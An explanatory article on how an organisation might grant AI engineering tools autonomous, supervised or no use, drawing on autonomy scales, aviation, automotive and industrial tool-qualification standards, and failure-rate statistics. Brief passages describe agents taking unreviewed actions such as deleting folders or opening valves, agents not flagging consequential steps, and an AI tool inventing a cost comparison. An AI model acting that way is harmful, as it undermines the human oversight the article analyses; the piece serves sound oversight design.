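# Choosing levels of autonomy for AI engineering tools from assurance evidence

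## What is being decided: tools, autonomy and evidence

Engineers have long used *engineering tools*, meaning software that helps to produce or check engineering work, as distinct from the product the customer receives. Compilers turn source code into machine code, simulators predict loads and flows, and analysers search programs for known kinds of mistake. An *artefact* is a piece of engineering work, such as code, a drawing, an analysis or a test. AI tools, most of them built on large language models (programs trained on very large bodies of text and code), now write software, draw up designs, run analyses and draft safety documents. They take on much wider tasks than a compiler does, and nobody can list in advance everything they might produce. An organisation that adopts one therefore has to decide, task by task, how far its output may go before a person looks at it. It bases that decision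 on *assurance evidence*, the recorded reasons for believing that a tool or its output is fit for a stated use.

A hypothetical company that makes industrial pumps has bought an AI coding tool and is considering it for three tasks: changing (a) internal test scripts, the small programs that engineers run to test a pump on the bench; (b) the operator display, which shows pressure, flow and alarms; and (c) the code that stops the pump when the pressure is too high.

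A broken test script usually wastes an hour of someone's time before they restore the previous version. A script that wrongly reports a pass is worse, since it can hide a fault in the pump itself, so the company would do well to exclude the tests that guard the overpressure code from task (a). A fault in the display can mislead an operator, but the automatic stop remains as a backup. A fault in the overpressure code may go unnoticed for years, until the pressure rises and the pump keeps running. The company could therefore reasonably let the tool change the other test scripts without review, require an engineer to accept every change to the display, and keep the tool away from the overpressure code until it has far better evidence. The same tool can have different permissions at the same time because whether it is trustworthy depends on the task.

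### The three outcomes

For each pairing of a tool with a kind of task, the decision has three possible results:

- *Autonomous use*: the tool's outputs or actions take effect without a person examining each one, though automatic checks and later audits may apply.
- *Supervised use*: a named person must accept each output or action before it takes effect.
- *Rejection*: the organisation does not use the tool for the task, and people or an established tool do the work.

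An output takes effect when other people or systems start to rely on it. A test script takes effect when a colleague can run it, and a change to display code takes effect when it enters the version that ships.

Ordinary office habits can make these definitions hard to apply. Suppose the engineer responsible for the display opens the queue, selects forty changes and accepts them all unread. A named person has accepted each change, as in supervised use, but nobody has examined any of them, as in autonomous use. The same problem arises in driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, classifies automated driving features by the role that the design expects of people, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road therefore still has the role of driver, and someone who has fallen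 asleep in a car that may need them to take over still counts as the person ready to do so.

That rule works for assigning responsibility, since the pump engineer remains answerable for all forty changes, but it doesn't work for estimating how many faults get through. A change nobody reads passes just as it would if there were no reviewer. For that estimate, "accept" has to mean examine and then decide. The company should therefore count Friday's batch as autonomous use, even though the engineer approved it, and check whether it has the evidence that autonomous use would need.

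Use is also autonomous when no one approves outputs beforehand but an engineer audits one in twenty afterwards. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 changes and 2 per cent of them, or 20, are faulty. A random audit of 50 changes will on average include one of the 20, found only after it has taken effect. The audit gives no protection from the other 19 until they are found too. It is still worth doing, because it lets the company estimate the *failure rate* (the share of outputs on a stated kind of task that do not meet the requirement) and gives it a reason to look for more faults.

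An automatic test that blocks release is harder to classify, because it does stop bad output in time. If the tool's change to a script fails the test, the change is blocked, and the company needs a *fallback*, a stated course of action such as passing the job to an engineer. But changes that pass take effect without a person examining them, so they are in autonomous use. The three outcomes only describe who examines what. The safety of the arrangement depends on the evidence, and a good automatic test may stop more faults than a tired reviewer would.

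Engineers may still use a tool that their company has rejected for a task. An engineer who asks the tool for a fix to the overpressure code, reads the answer and types it in by hand has made supervised use of the tool, however the company classifies this in its policy.

### Producing an artefact and acting on a system

People use "autonomy" both for a tool whose work goes out unexamined and for a tool that acts directly on systems. The pump manufacturer needs to distinguish between the two. When the tool saves a new test script for review, a person or an automatic check can still examine it before it has any effect. Many AI tools also work as *agents*, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent asked to repair a script may install a software package, delete a folder, restart the bench controller and run the script to see whether it works.

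By the time the engineer opens the finished script, those commands have all run. If one of them erased the bench's calibration records, or opened a valve on a pump under pressure, the script may still be correct, and reviewing it would not reveal the problem. The company would have supervised the artefact but left the actions autonomous, probably without noticing. It has to set permissions for artefacts and actions separately. Supervising actions means approving each command before it runs, which is slow. The company can also confine the tool to a copy of the system, where a bad command damages only the copy.

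*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention to act and to carry it out, and for an AI agent it depends on the functions the agent can call. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent's developers intend it to operate without the user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has access to many systems but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper treats the two as separately adjustable, and for the pump manufacturer, limiting agency is often easier. An administrator can cut the tool's connection to the bench controller in a few minutes, which removes the open valve as a possible failure without adding any reviews.

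### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have been grading automation for almost fifty years. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their well-known scale has ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing all of it. Because the scale has only one dimension, more automation always means less human control. Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously readers had taken the level descriptions.

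*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the single scale of automation into four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The pump manufacturer, for example, might have its tool collect and analyse bench logs unsupervised, while an engineer chooses the repair and makes it.

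SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A level applies to a feature, not to the car as a whole. One car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, all using much the same hardware and software. For the pump manufacturer, levels apply to tasks in the same way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), set out four levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 0 the system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists people who decide, at Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The change from Level 1 to Level 2 is largely from advising to acting. Under EASA's 2024 concept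 paper, the human user carries out every action at Level 1, while a Level 2 system can select and carry out actions as long as the user can override them at any time. Being able to override an action is a weaker control than having to accept it beforehand, so a Level 2 tool could well be in autonomous use as defined above. In June, EASA (2026) published draft Level 3 guidance for comment, which covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

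Feng and colleagues designed their scale for the kind of AI agents engineers now use, and its levels differ in what the user still has to do. The last column of the table adds the closest of the three outcomes for each level.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; carries out its own suggestions only after approval | Plans and drives the work | Supervised use |
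| Collaborator | Works through its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan and the output; can take over at any time | Either, depending on whether the user examines every item |
| Consultant | Plans and works alone for long stretches, asking for advice | Gives feedback and direction; may have no means of taking over | Mostly autonomous use |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Gives or refuses approval; supplies passwords | Supervised use for the actions it flags, autonomous use for the rest |
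| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs; has only an emergency off-switch | Autonomous use |

The approver role involves less supervision than its name suggests, because an approver sees only what the agent brings forward. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the resulting difficulties as open questions: an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and users who have lost interest may approve whatever appears.

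Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. They illustrate this by describing one agent at all five levels, keeping its model, functions and task the same. The model can operate a computer, and the agent can navigate the screen, browse, run code and write documents. Its task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is a collaborator, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user does the data analysis. When the user is an approver, the agent picks its own datasets and interrupts only for things like a login or the format of the report. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers the report without involving them.

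The claim holds, and it is useful to the pump manufacturer, which need not let a tool run alone just because the tool scores well on benchmarks. A company can limit a strong tool to supervised use, though this takes reviewers' time. Separating autonomy from capability is less useful for a weak tool, because letting it work alone on a hard task does not improve its work. Feng and colleagues allow for this when they give the less capable agent "well-scoped and simple tasks" to do by itself. They also write mainly for developers of agents, whereas the pump manufacturer is a customer. It can tighten the vendor's design by requiring approvals or withholding access, but it may not be able to add a pause that the software doesn't support.

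### What the scales leave out

The company cannot determine from any of this which level its tool has earned. SAE International says that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and express the manufacturer's intention, and that no complete set of tests could verify the level of an automated driving feature. The document imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it fails to meet the definition of some level. A feature designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every journey. That convention would not suit the pump manufacturer, because a tool on trial, with an engineer accepting each change, is in supervised use whatever its makers intend for it later.

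Parasuraman and colleagues offer criteria for choosing a level. The main one is how automation affects the people who work with it. The reliability of the automation and the severity of its consequences are secondary, and the criteria do not set a numerical threshold for reliability.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a way to test an agent's level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its score falls short of a threshold, they repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or refuses, then with one who also advises, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needs determines its level. This is slightly at odds with the paper's claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since a stronger model will need less help and so receive a higher level, however its designers meant it to behave. The paper also does not set the threshold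 or tie it to the harm that a failure would do. It proposes autonomy certificates based on proof that an agent stays at or below a given level, but such proof would not show that the level is safe for overpressure code.

EASA is a partial exception. Its 2024 concept paper bases the assurance objectives an applicant must meet on both the AI level and the criticality of the application. For now, EASA does not accept machine-learning components in the most critical functions, because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the objectives. Its 2026 paper extends the principle to the tools that aviation organisations use, where the effort should match the safety risk and the reliance placed on the output. *Tool qualification* is the formal process by which a safety standard lets users rely on a tool's output without checking it in full. Under the 2026 paper, a tool may not need qualification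 if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which shifts the question from the level of autonomy to the evidence behind it.

There are three kinds of evidence. Tests of the tool measure how well it does on tasks chosen for the purpose, before anyone relies on it. Checks of each output use human review, automatic tests or mathematical proof. A *track record* consists of the results of the tool's past use on real work. When the pump manufacturer installs its tool, the company has the vendor's test results and whatever checks it already runs on code written by people, but no track record.

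## How much evidence a use demands

Vendor test results and ordinary code checks may be enough evidence for one use of an AI tool and far too little for another. Engineers had the same problem with compilers, code generators and test software long before AI. If a compiler mistranslates one line of the overpressure code, the pump may fail to stop even though an engineer wrote the line correctly and a colleague reviewed it. Nobody wants to check all of a compiler's output by hand, so the committees that write safety standards devised tool qualification.

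TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), an article by a company that sells compilers and debuggers, gives three reasons why the risk from tool errors may be acceptably low. The errors may be unlikely, other development steps may detect them, or the errors may be unable to affect anything critical to safety.

A low failure rate can make up for weak checks, and vice versa. Let *f* be the tool's failure rate and *c* the *catch rate*, the share of faulty outputs that later reviews and tests stop. Out of *N* outputs, about *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*) will be faulty and still take effect. Suppose again that 20 of the pump manufacturer's 1,000 changes are faulty, a failure rate of 2 per cent. If later tests catch 90 per cent of the faults, about two take effect. The result would be the same for a tool with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent and no later tests. The calculation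 doesn't account for harm, so the company also has to consider whether those two faults are in the operator display or in the overpressure code.

A company seldom knows either rate when it chooses a tool, so the main schemes for aviation, cars and industrial equipment sort tools into a few classes using rough judgements about harm and detection rather than a calculation.

### Aviation: DO-330

DO-330 is the guidance on tools that accompanies DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's own processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. A project team that needs to qualify a tool starts by deciding which of three criteria describes its use:

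- *Criterion 1*: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error. Compilers and code generators belong here.
- *Criterion 2*: the tool automates some verification, and the team uses the result to justify cutting other verification or development work.
- *Criterion 3*: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team cuts no other work because of it.

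The team then combines the criterion with the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. The result is a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
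| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A static analyser examines code without running it. On Level A software, it needs only TQL-5 if it replaces a manual search for the same mistakes. The same analyser needs TQL-4 if the team also cites a clean result as a reason to skip some of the tests, because those tests might have caught mistakes the analyser missed.

Every qualification starts from *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool has to do for this project. According to TASKING, they should be verifiable, consistent with one another and detailed enough to define the tool's intended function. At TQL-5 the team can test the tool against these requirements without examining its internals. From TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 also sets objectives for the tool's developers, including for the tool's own requirements and how they verified it.

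Qualification applies to one project at a time, and a certificate from an inspection body does not replace it. The vendor can supply test cases and documents, but the user has to show that the tool is dependable enough for the intended use. According to TASKING, civil aviation permits only one approach, which is to verify the tool itself, feature by feature, in the environment where the team will run it. Other industries often accept a tool because it has a good history or a sound development process.

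### Cars: ISO 26262

Model Engineering Solutions, a vendor of automotive software tools, describes two steps in Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A company first classifies the tool, then qualifies it if its class requires it.

Two judgements determine a tool's classification, called its tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, or leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that its process will prevent or detect the tool's wrong outputs, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

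| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is slightly misleading. The level expresses how much confidence in the tool the use requires, so TCL1 is the least demanding and needs no qualification at all. For TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four methods:

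- increased confidence from use, which depends on how much a history of successful use can show statistically;
- evaluation of the process by which the vendor developed the tool;
- validation, which means testing the tool against its requirements;
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard.

The choice of method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade of risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). At TCL3, the standard most strongly recommends validation or development to a safety standard for ASIL C and D, and the other two methods for ASIL A and B. At TCL2, it most strongly recommends validation or development to a safety standard only for ASIL D.

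In aviation, the severity of a failure helps to set the tool's qualification level, but in cars it affects only the choice of qualification method, and at TCL1 it has no effect. A car maker could therefore use a very unreliable tool on ASIL D software without qualifying it, if it can defend the claim that its process will detect the tool's errors.

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an NVIDIA AI tool that relies on such a claim. It was presented at a June workshop in London organised by the ELISA Project, which works on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The tool uses language models to look for software requirements for NVIDIA's DriveOS that are incorrect, incomplete, inconsistent or badly broken down. It raises flags and cannot edit anything. The tool was built because thousands of artefacts produce tens of millions of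 pairs to compare, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand.

Di Miscio and Saracino divided the tool's operation into eight phases and asked where an error could arise in each and whether it could reach the output. Five phases are deterministic and two are mixed. The language models do most of their work in the remaining one, where they can raise a false alarm or pass a defective requirement. A missed defect may surface only late in development, so the tool could affect safety (TI2). They consider the measures in the tool's design, checks on its inputs and outputs, workflow rules and later development work enough for high confidence that errors will be detected (TD1). The expected result is TCL1, which requires no tool qualification. In return, they accept that the tool's findings can support the case that the requirements are adequate but must never be the only evidence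 for it. They also tune the tool to miss as few defects as possible, which produces more false alarms.

The classification is reasonable as long as engineers keep reviewing the requirements as carefully as before. It is uncertain whether they will, and Di Miscio and Saracino themselves list complacency among the risks of an AI reviewer. An engineer who sees no flag may read less closely, which would lower the confidence in detection even though the paperwork still records it as high. There are also tens of millions of pairs to compare, which no one will do by hand, so the tool will be the only check on most of them. If it misses a conflict between two requirements, the conflict will be found in later work or not at all. That may still be better than never comparing the pairs, provided no one assumes that an unflagged pair is sound.

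### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

The pump manufacturer would probably work under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It puts development tools into three classes:

- *T1*: the tool's output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code of the safety-related system. A text editor is an example.
- *T2*: the tool supports testing or verification, so an error in it can leave a defect hidden but cannot create one. Static analysers and tools that measure test coverage are examples.
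- *T3*: the tool's output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code, as a compiler's does.

For T2 and T3 tools, the company needs documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour. It also has to assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the software. It must then take suitable measures, such as checking the output or using a second, different tool for the same job. For a T3 tool, it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. This evidence can come from successful use in similar applications, validation, or both. Without it, the company must have effective measures to control any failures that the tool's faults cause in the finished system.

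Unlike ISO 26262, IEC 61508 does not consider error detection when classifying a tool. A T3 tool stays T3 however closely engineers check its output, though the checks affect what else the company has to show. The pump manufacturer's three tasks would be classified roughly as follows.

| Task | Class | Output fully checked | Output unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Test scripts, without the overpressure tests | None, because the scripts do not verify the safety function | No evidence needed under the standard | No evidence needed under the standard |
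| (b) Operator display | None if the display is separate from the safety function; otherwise T3 | If T3, as for task (c) | If T3, as for task (c) |
| (c) Overpressure code | T3 | Checks count as mitigation; missing evidence about the tool still needs an answer | Evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation |

Task (a) falls outside the scheme only because the company left out the tests that guard the overpressure code. With those tests included, the tool would be T2, and its typical failure would be to write a test that cannot fail. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the function under test, so it passes whatever temperature the function returns. An engineer who checks only that the tests pass would not notice the fault.

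Whether the standard covers an AI tool that changes the display software depends on the pump's design. If the display runs on its own processor and the company claims no safety benefit from its alarms, the standard does not apply to the tool. Many products run the display and the control code on one processor to save money. In that case, unless the design keeps a display fault from disturbing the stop function, the company has to treat all of that software as safety-related, and the AI tool becomes T3 even for display changes that seem harmless. The company should determine whether the display software is safety-related before it assigns reviews.

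For task (c), suppose an engineer who could have written the overpressure code reads every line that the tool produces, and the company then runs its full set of existing tests. T3 is the safer classification for the tool, because on the plain wording of the standard, source code contributes to the executable whoever or whatever writes it. One could argue for T1, the class that covers text editors, but a text editor doesn't choose the logic. Under T3, the review and the tests count as mitigation, but the company still has no evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation, so it needs something to control the failures that could follow. A mechanical relief valve or a second stop function written separately by other engineers might serve. An assessor might accept less, since the current edition of the standard dates from 2010 and its committee cannot have had language models in mind.

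The company should reject the tool for unchecked work on the overpressure code. It has no history with the tool, and general coding benchmarks are poor evidence of how well the tool would handle code for pump controllers.

### Rules for AI tools

None of these three schemes mentions AI, but regulators have begun to apply the same reasoning to it. In its 2026 paper, EASA exempts tools whose output someone fully and independently verifies. When an organisation relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA holds that it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Each area of aviation would apply its own risk-based filter to decide which tools need qualification.

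To qualify for the exemption, an organisation must have every output checked "fully and independently", which may take up much of the time the tool saves. Spot audits and approvals given without reading the output would not count. Independence is harder to define, especially when the checker is another AI model.

The detailed rules are still some way off. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate stream of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the concept paper and the general rules on trustworthy AI. EASA proposed the general rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. It had still not responded to them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a site about drone regulation, lists AI verification tools without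 independent human checks among the proposal's exclusions. If that summary is right, the proposal offers no way to approve an AI checker that works alone.

Outside aviation, the most relevant forthcoming text is ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which entered the work programme in May 2024. It was still a draft in June 2026, when the ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* slides highlighted its Annex C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A planned second part will give guidance on using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for that part from the German standards body DIN, says the part should be used with the existing functional safety standards, so the pump manufacturer would still need IEC 61508.

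Some schemes rank AI by where it is used. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes one in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. The scheme rates AI inside a safety function as highly critical and AI that helps to develop a safety function as less critical. KAN objects that this ranking ignores the actual risk from the whole system. An AI tool that writes the wrong pressure limit into the pump's code can do as much damage as an AI model in the controller that misreads the pressure, and the wrong limit will be there every time the pump runs.

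NASA is more cautious than EASA. Until its policy changes, it recommends that projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case for the AI along with risk controls.

### The case against qualifying AI tools

Many safety engineers think that no one can qualify an AI tool at present. At the London workshop, Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit with no person involved. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) answers that AI results are probabilistic approximations, which do not really fit a process that expects predictable tools, and that projects need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. According to the ELISA Project's recap of the workshop, the working assumption is to use AI,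 keep a person in the loop and claim no credit for AI output. In September 2025, Seres had similarly judged DO-330's qualification levels "currently not feasible for LLMs".

Charrier's argument is mainly about varying outputs. Two more difficulties often go with it, and EASA mentions both: requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data, and such systems can be sensitive to model updates. Put together, the argument runs:

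1. To qualify a tool, a company must show that it meets stated requirements in the environment where engineers will use it.
2. An AI tool can produce different outputs from the same input, so passing a test once does not show that it will pass again.
3. Nobody can write requirements for an AI tool that are precise enough to test.
4. Vendors change their models often, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next.
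5. Therefore nobody can qualify an AI tool at present, and a person has to check its output.

Varying output does not always rule out qualifying a tool. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the airborne software standard, restricted qualification to deterministic tools, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration relaxed this in Order 8110.49, which allowed a tool with varying output to count as deterministic if the user could show that every possible variation was correct. The order kept the strict meaning for tools that affect the final executable program, which would presumably include an AI tool that writes flight code. Repeatability is also weak evidence of correctness. A language model with its randomness switched off may give the same wrong answer every time, and a small change in the wording of the request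 can still change the answer.

Qualification requires an acceptably low risk of undetected error, and a company can estimate that risk by sampling when a tool's output varies. If it draws 300 tasks at random from the kind it cares about and finds no faulty output, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That might be good enough for test scripts, but it is nowhere near enough for overpressure code that nobody checks. To show a rate ten times lower, the company would need about ten times as many tasks. The variation is a disadvantage, because an AI tool that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow, whereas a compiler will pass it again.

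Charrier also doubts whether anyone can evaluate an AI tool's false positives and false negatives, but for some work this is fairly easy. A company can, for example, plant known defects in old code and count how many the tool finds. Charrier is also concerned about how the vendor trained the model and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The company doesn't need this information to measure how often the tool fails, though it would help the company guess where the tool will fail.

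The lack of precise requirements is a more serious problem, and how serious depends on the task. "Write correct code" is useless as a tool operational requirement because no finite set of tests could verify it. The company can write a testable requirement by narrowing the use. For example, it might let the tool change only the text labels on the display, and require that each label match an approved list and every other file stay unchanged. An engineer or a short script can test that requirement. However, a tool that may only change labels is worth much less than one that can redesign the alarm page.

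For safety analysis, even a narrow requirement may not help. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that such analysis often has no single correct answer to test against. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experienced engineers analysing the same system will draw different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident), and no one can confirm before the product is in use that an analysis has found every hazard. A company could still require an AI tool to use the right template and cite the right clauses, but it could not write a testable requirement that the tool find every hazard.

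How often a model changes depends partly on how a company buys it. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes. With a hosted model, it depends on the vendor to keep the old version available and unaltered. The company also has to freeze everything else that shapes the output, including the standing instructions, the documents that the tool can search and the programs that it can call. Conventional tools change too. Under IEC 61508, a company must qualify each new version but may reuse earlier evidence if it can show that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults. A compiler's release notes can support that claim. A retrained language model has no comparable list of changes, and almost any of its behaviour might have shifted, so it is safer to run the whole test set again. This takes much more work if engineers have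 to mark the results than if a computer can.

The argument leaves out what may be the biggest obstacle, at least in aviation. From TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 covers how the developer built the tool, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, not from a design that can be traced to requirements. Sampling, a narrower use and a frozen version don't change that, so the sceptics are right for now about tools that write Level A, B or C software unchecked. At TQL-5, the team can test the tool from outside. An AI tool that searches for one well-defined kind of defect, in addition to all the existing checks, might qualify at that level. This is possible in principle, though the team would still have to persuade the certification authority.

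When an AI tool cannot be qualified, a conventional tool that has already been qualified can verify some of its outputs in place of a person. The company then needs evidence about the checker and very little about the AI tool. Pellecchia, Carminati and Gurvitz (2026), in *ELISA Tools Working Group*, accept that qualifying AI tools "requires new ideas", and one of their planned tools, Tigran, seems to take this approach. It will use AI to sort the many places where the Linux kernel breaks the MISRA and CERT-C coding rules. A violation counts as harmless only if there is proof that it cannot cause a failure in a particular configuration, and every other violation remains a potential issue. If the AI fails to find a proof, engineers lose some time but safety does not suffer. A mistaken proof could compromise safety, because the group intends projects to use the harmless classifications directly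 in their safety cases. The proofs therefore need a reliable checker, and how much evidence Tigran itself needs depends on what that checker is.

Human checking may be weaker than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. At the London workshop, a presenter had to tell the audience to disregard a cost comparison on the slides because an AI search tool had invented it. Siddique argues that reading an AI-generated safety analysis also narrows what an engineer thinks to look for, so the same tool can improve or degrade the work depending on how people use it. Siddique therefore proposes that companies qualify the whole workflow, including the people, and criticises Annex C of the draft TS 22440 for lacking any model of this effect. The proposal fits the older schemes better than Siddique acknowledges, since the detection rating in ISO 26262 already describes the process around a tool. But that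 rating is usually an engineer's judgement. The pump manufacturer could instead measure detection by slipping known faults into the queue of display changes and counting how many its reviewers catch.

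## What testing a tool shows

To measure the tool, the pump manufacturer has to give it tasks, check the outputs and count the faulty ones. Slipping known faults into a review queue measures the reviewers instead. Each task is a trial and the full set is a sample, so the result applies only to the kind of task sampled. The company should write down what kind that is before it starts. "Changes to the layout and wording of existing display pages" is narrow enough for an engineer to pick examples at random from past jobs, but "display changes" is too loose. The company also has to keep the tool and its settings unchanged throughout the test.

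### How much a clean result proves

If the tool completes *n* trials and the engineers find nothing wrong with any output, its failure rate may still be above zero. A tool that fails once in a thousand tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred without a mistake. The company can calculate the highest failure rate at which *n* trials with no errors found would still be plausible.

If the failure rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians give up on a value of *f* once it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The boundary lies where (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

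*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *f*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the exact sample sizes as 299 clean trials to support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent and 2,995 to support at most 0.1 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure describes the test method. If the tool's true failure rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of 299 trials would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the tool is good enough. That probability would also depend on what the company believed before the tests, as in Bayesian treatments of past use.

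To support the claim that a tool fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the company needs 299 trials if there are no faulty outputs, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two. It can't have the vendor fix a fault and then continue the count, because the repaired tool is a new version. It also can't keep restarting until a campaign has no faults. A tool that fails 1 per cent of the time has a one in twenty chance of passing each campaign, so it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of twenty campaigns. Even a tool that fails only once in a thousand tasks, ten times better than the target, has about a one in four chance of at least one fault in 299 trials.

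Most of the effort goes into marking the outputs. If an engineer needs half an hour for each one, 299 trials take about four working weeks and 2,995 take about forty. The vendor may well replace the model before the longer test is finished.

### How trials mislead

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so running thirty tasks ten times each may not amount to 300 trials. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports repeated attempts by an agent built on GPT-5 at software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every repeat gave the same result as the first attempt, thirty tasks run ten times each would be worth only thirty trials, and no failures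 would support an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, not 1 per cent. Repeats do show whether a tool is erratic, but new tasks tighten the bound far more.

The sample must also resemble the work the tool will do. Suppose that nine display changes in ten only move or reword something and the tenth alters the logic that decides when an alarm appears. A random sample of 299 will contain about thirty alarm changes. If all 299 are clean, the company can claim an error rate of no more than 1 per cent for display changes as a whole, but only about 9.5 per cent for alarm changes, which matter most. Treating alarm changes as a separate kind of task, with a sample of their own, would address this. The mix of tasks can also shift after the trials, because engineers who come to like a tool tend to give it harder jobs.

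Finally, someone has to mark the outputs correctly. If a marker spots only half of the faults, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 299 apparently clean trials support a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Marking correct outputs as wrong is also common. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible, so a model would lose marks for answering correctly and gain them for reproducing the error. That much noise hardly matters when the best score is 40 per cent, but it makes the benchmark useless for telling a 1 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one.

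### Failure rates too low to test

Testing can't practically show that the most critical software is reliable enough. In civil aviation, a failure that could bring down an aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take about 340 years.

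Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and examined two ways around it. Reliability growth models forecast a program's failure rate from the pace at which testers find and fix its faults, but for failure rates this low they also need an impractical amount of testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low rates.

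Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They point out that someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a given number of hours without failure can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. They accept that combining test results with other evidence, such as good development practice, can justify more confidence than either alone, but not as much as ultrahigh dependability requires.

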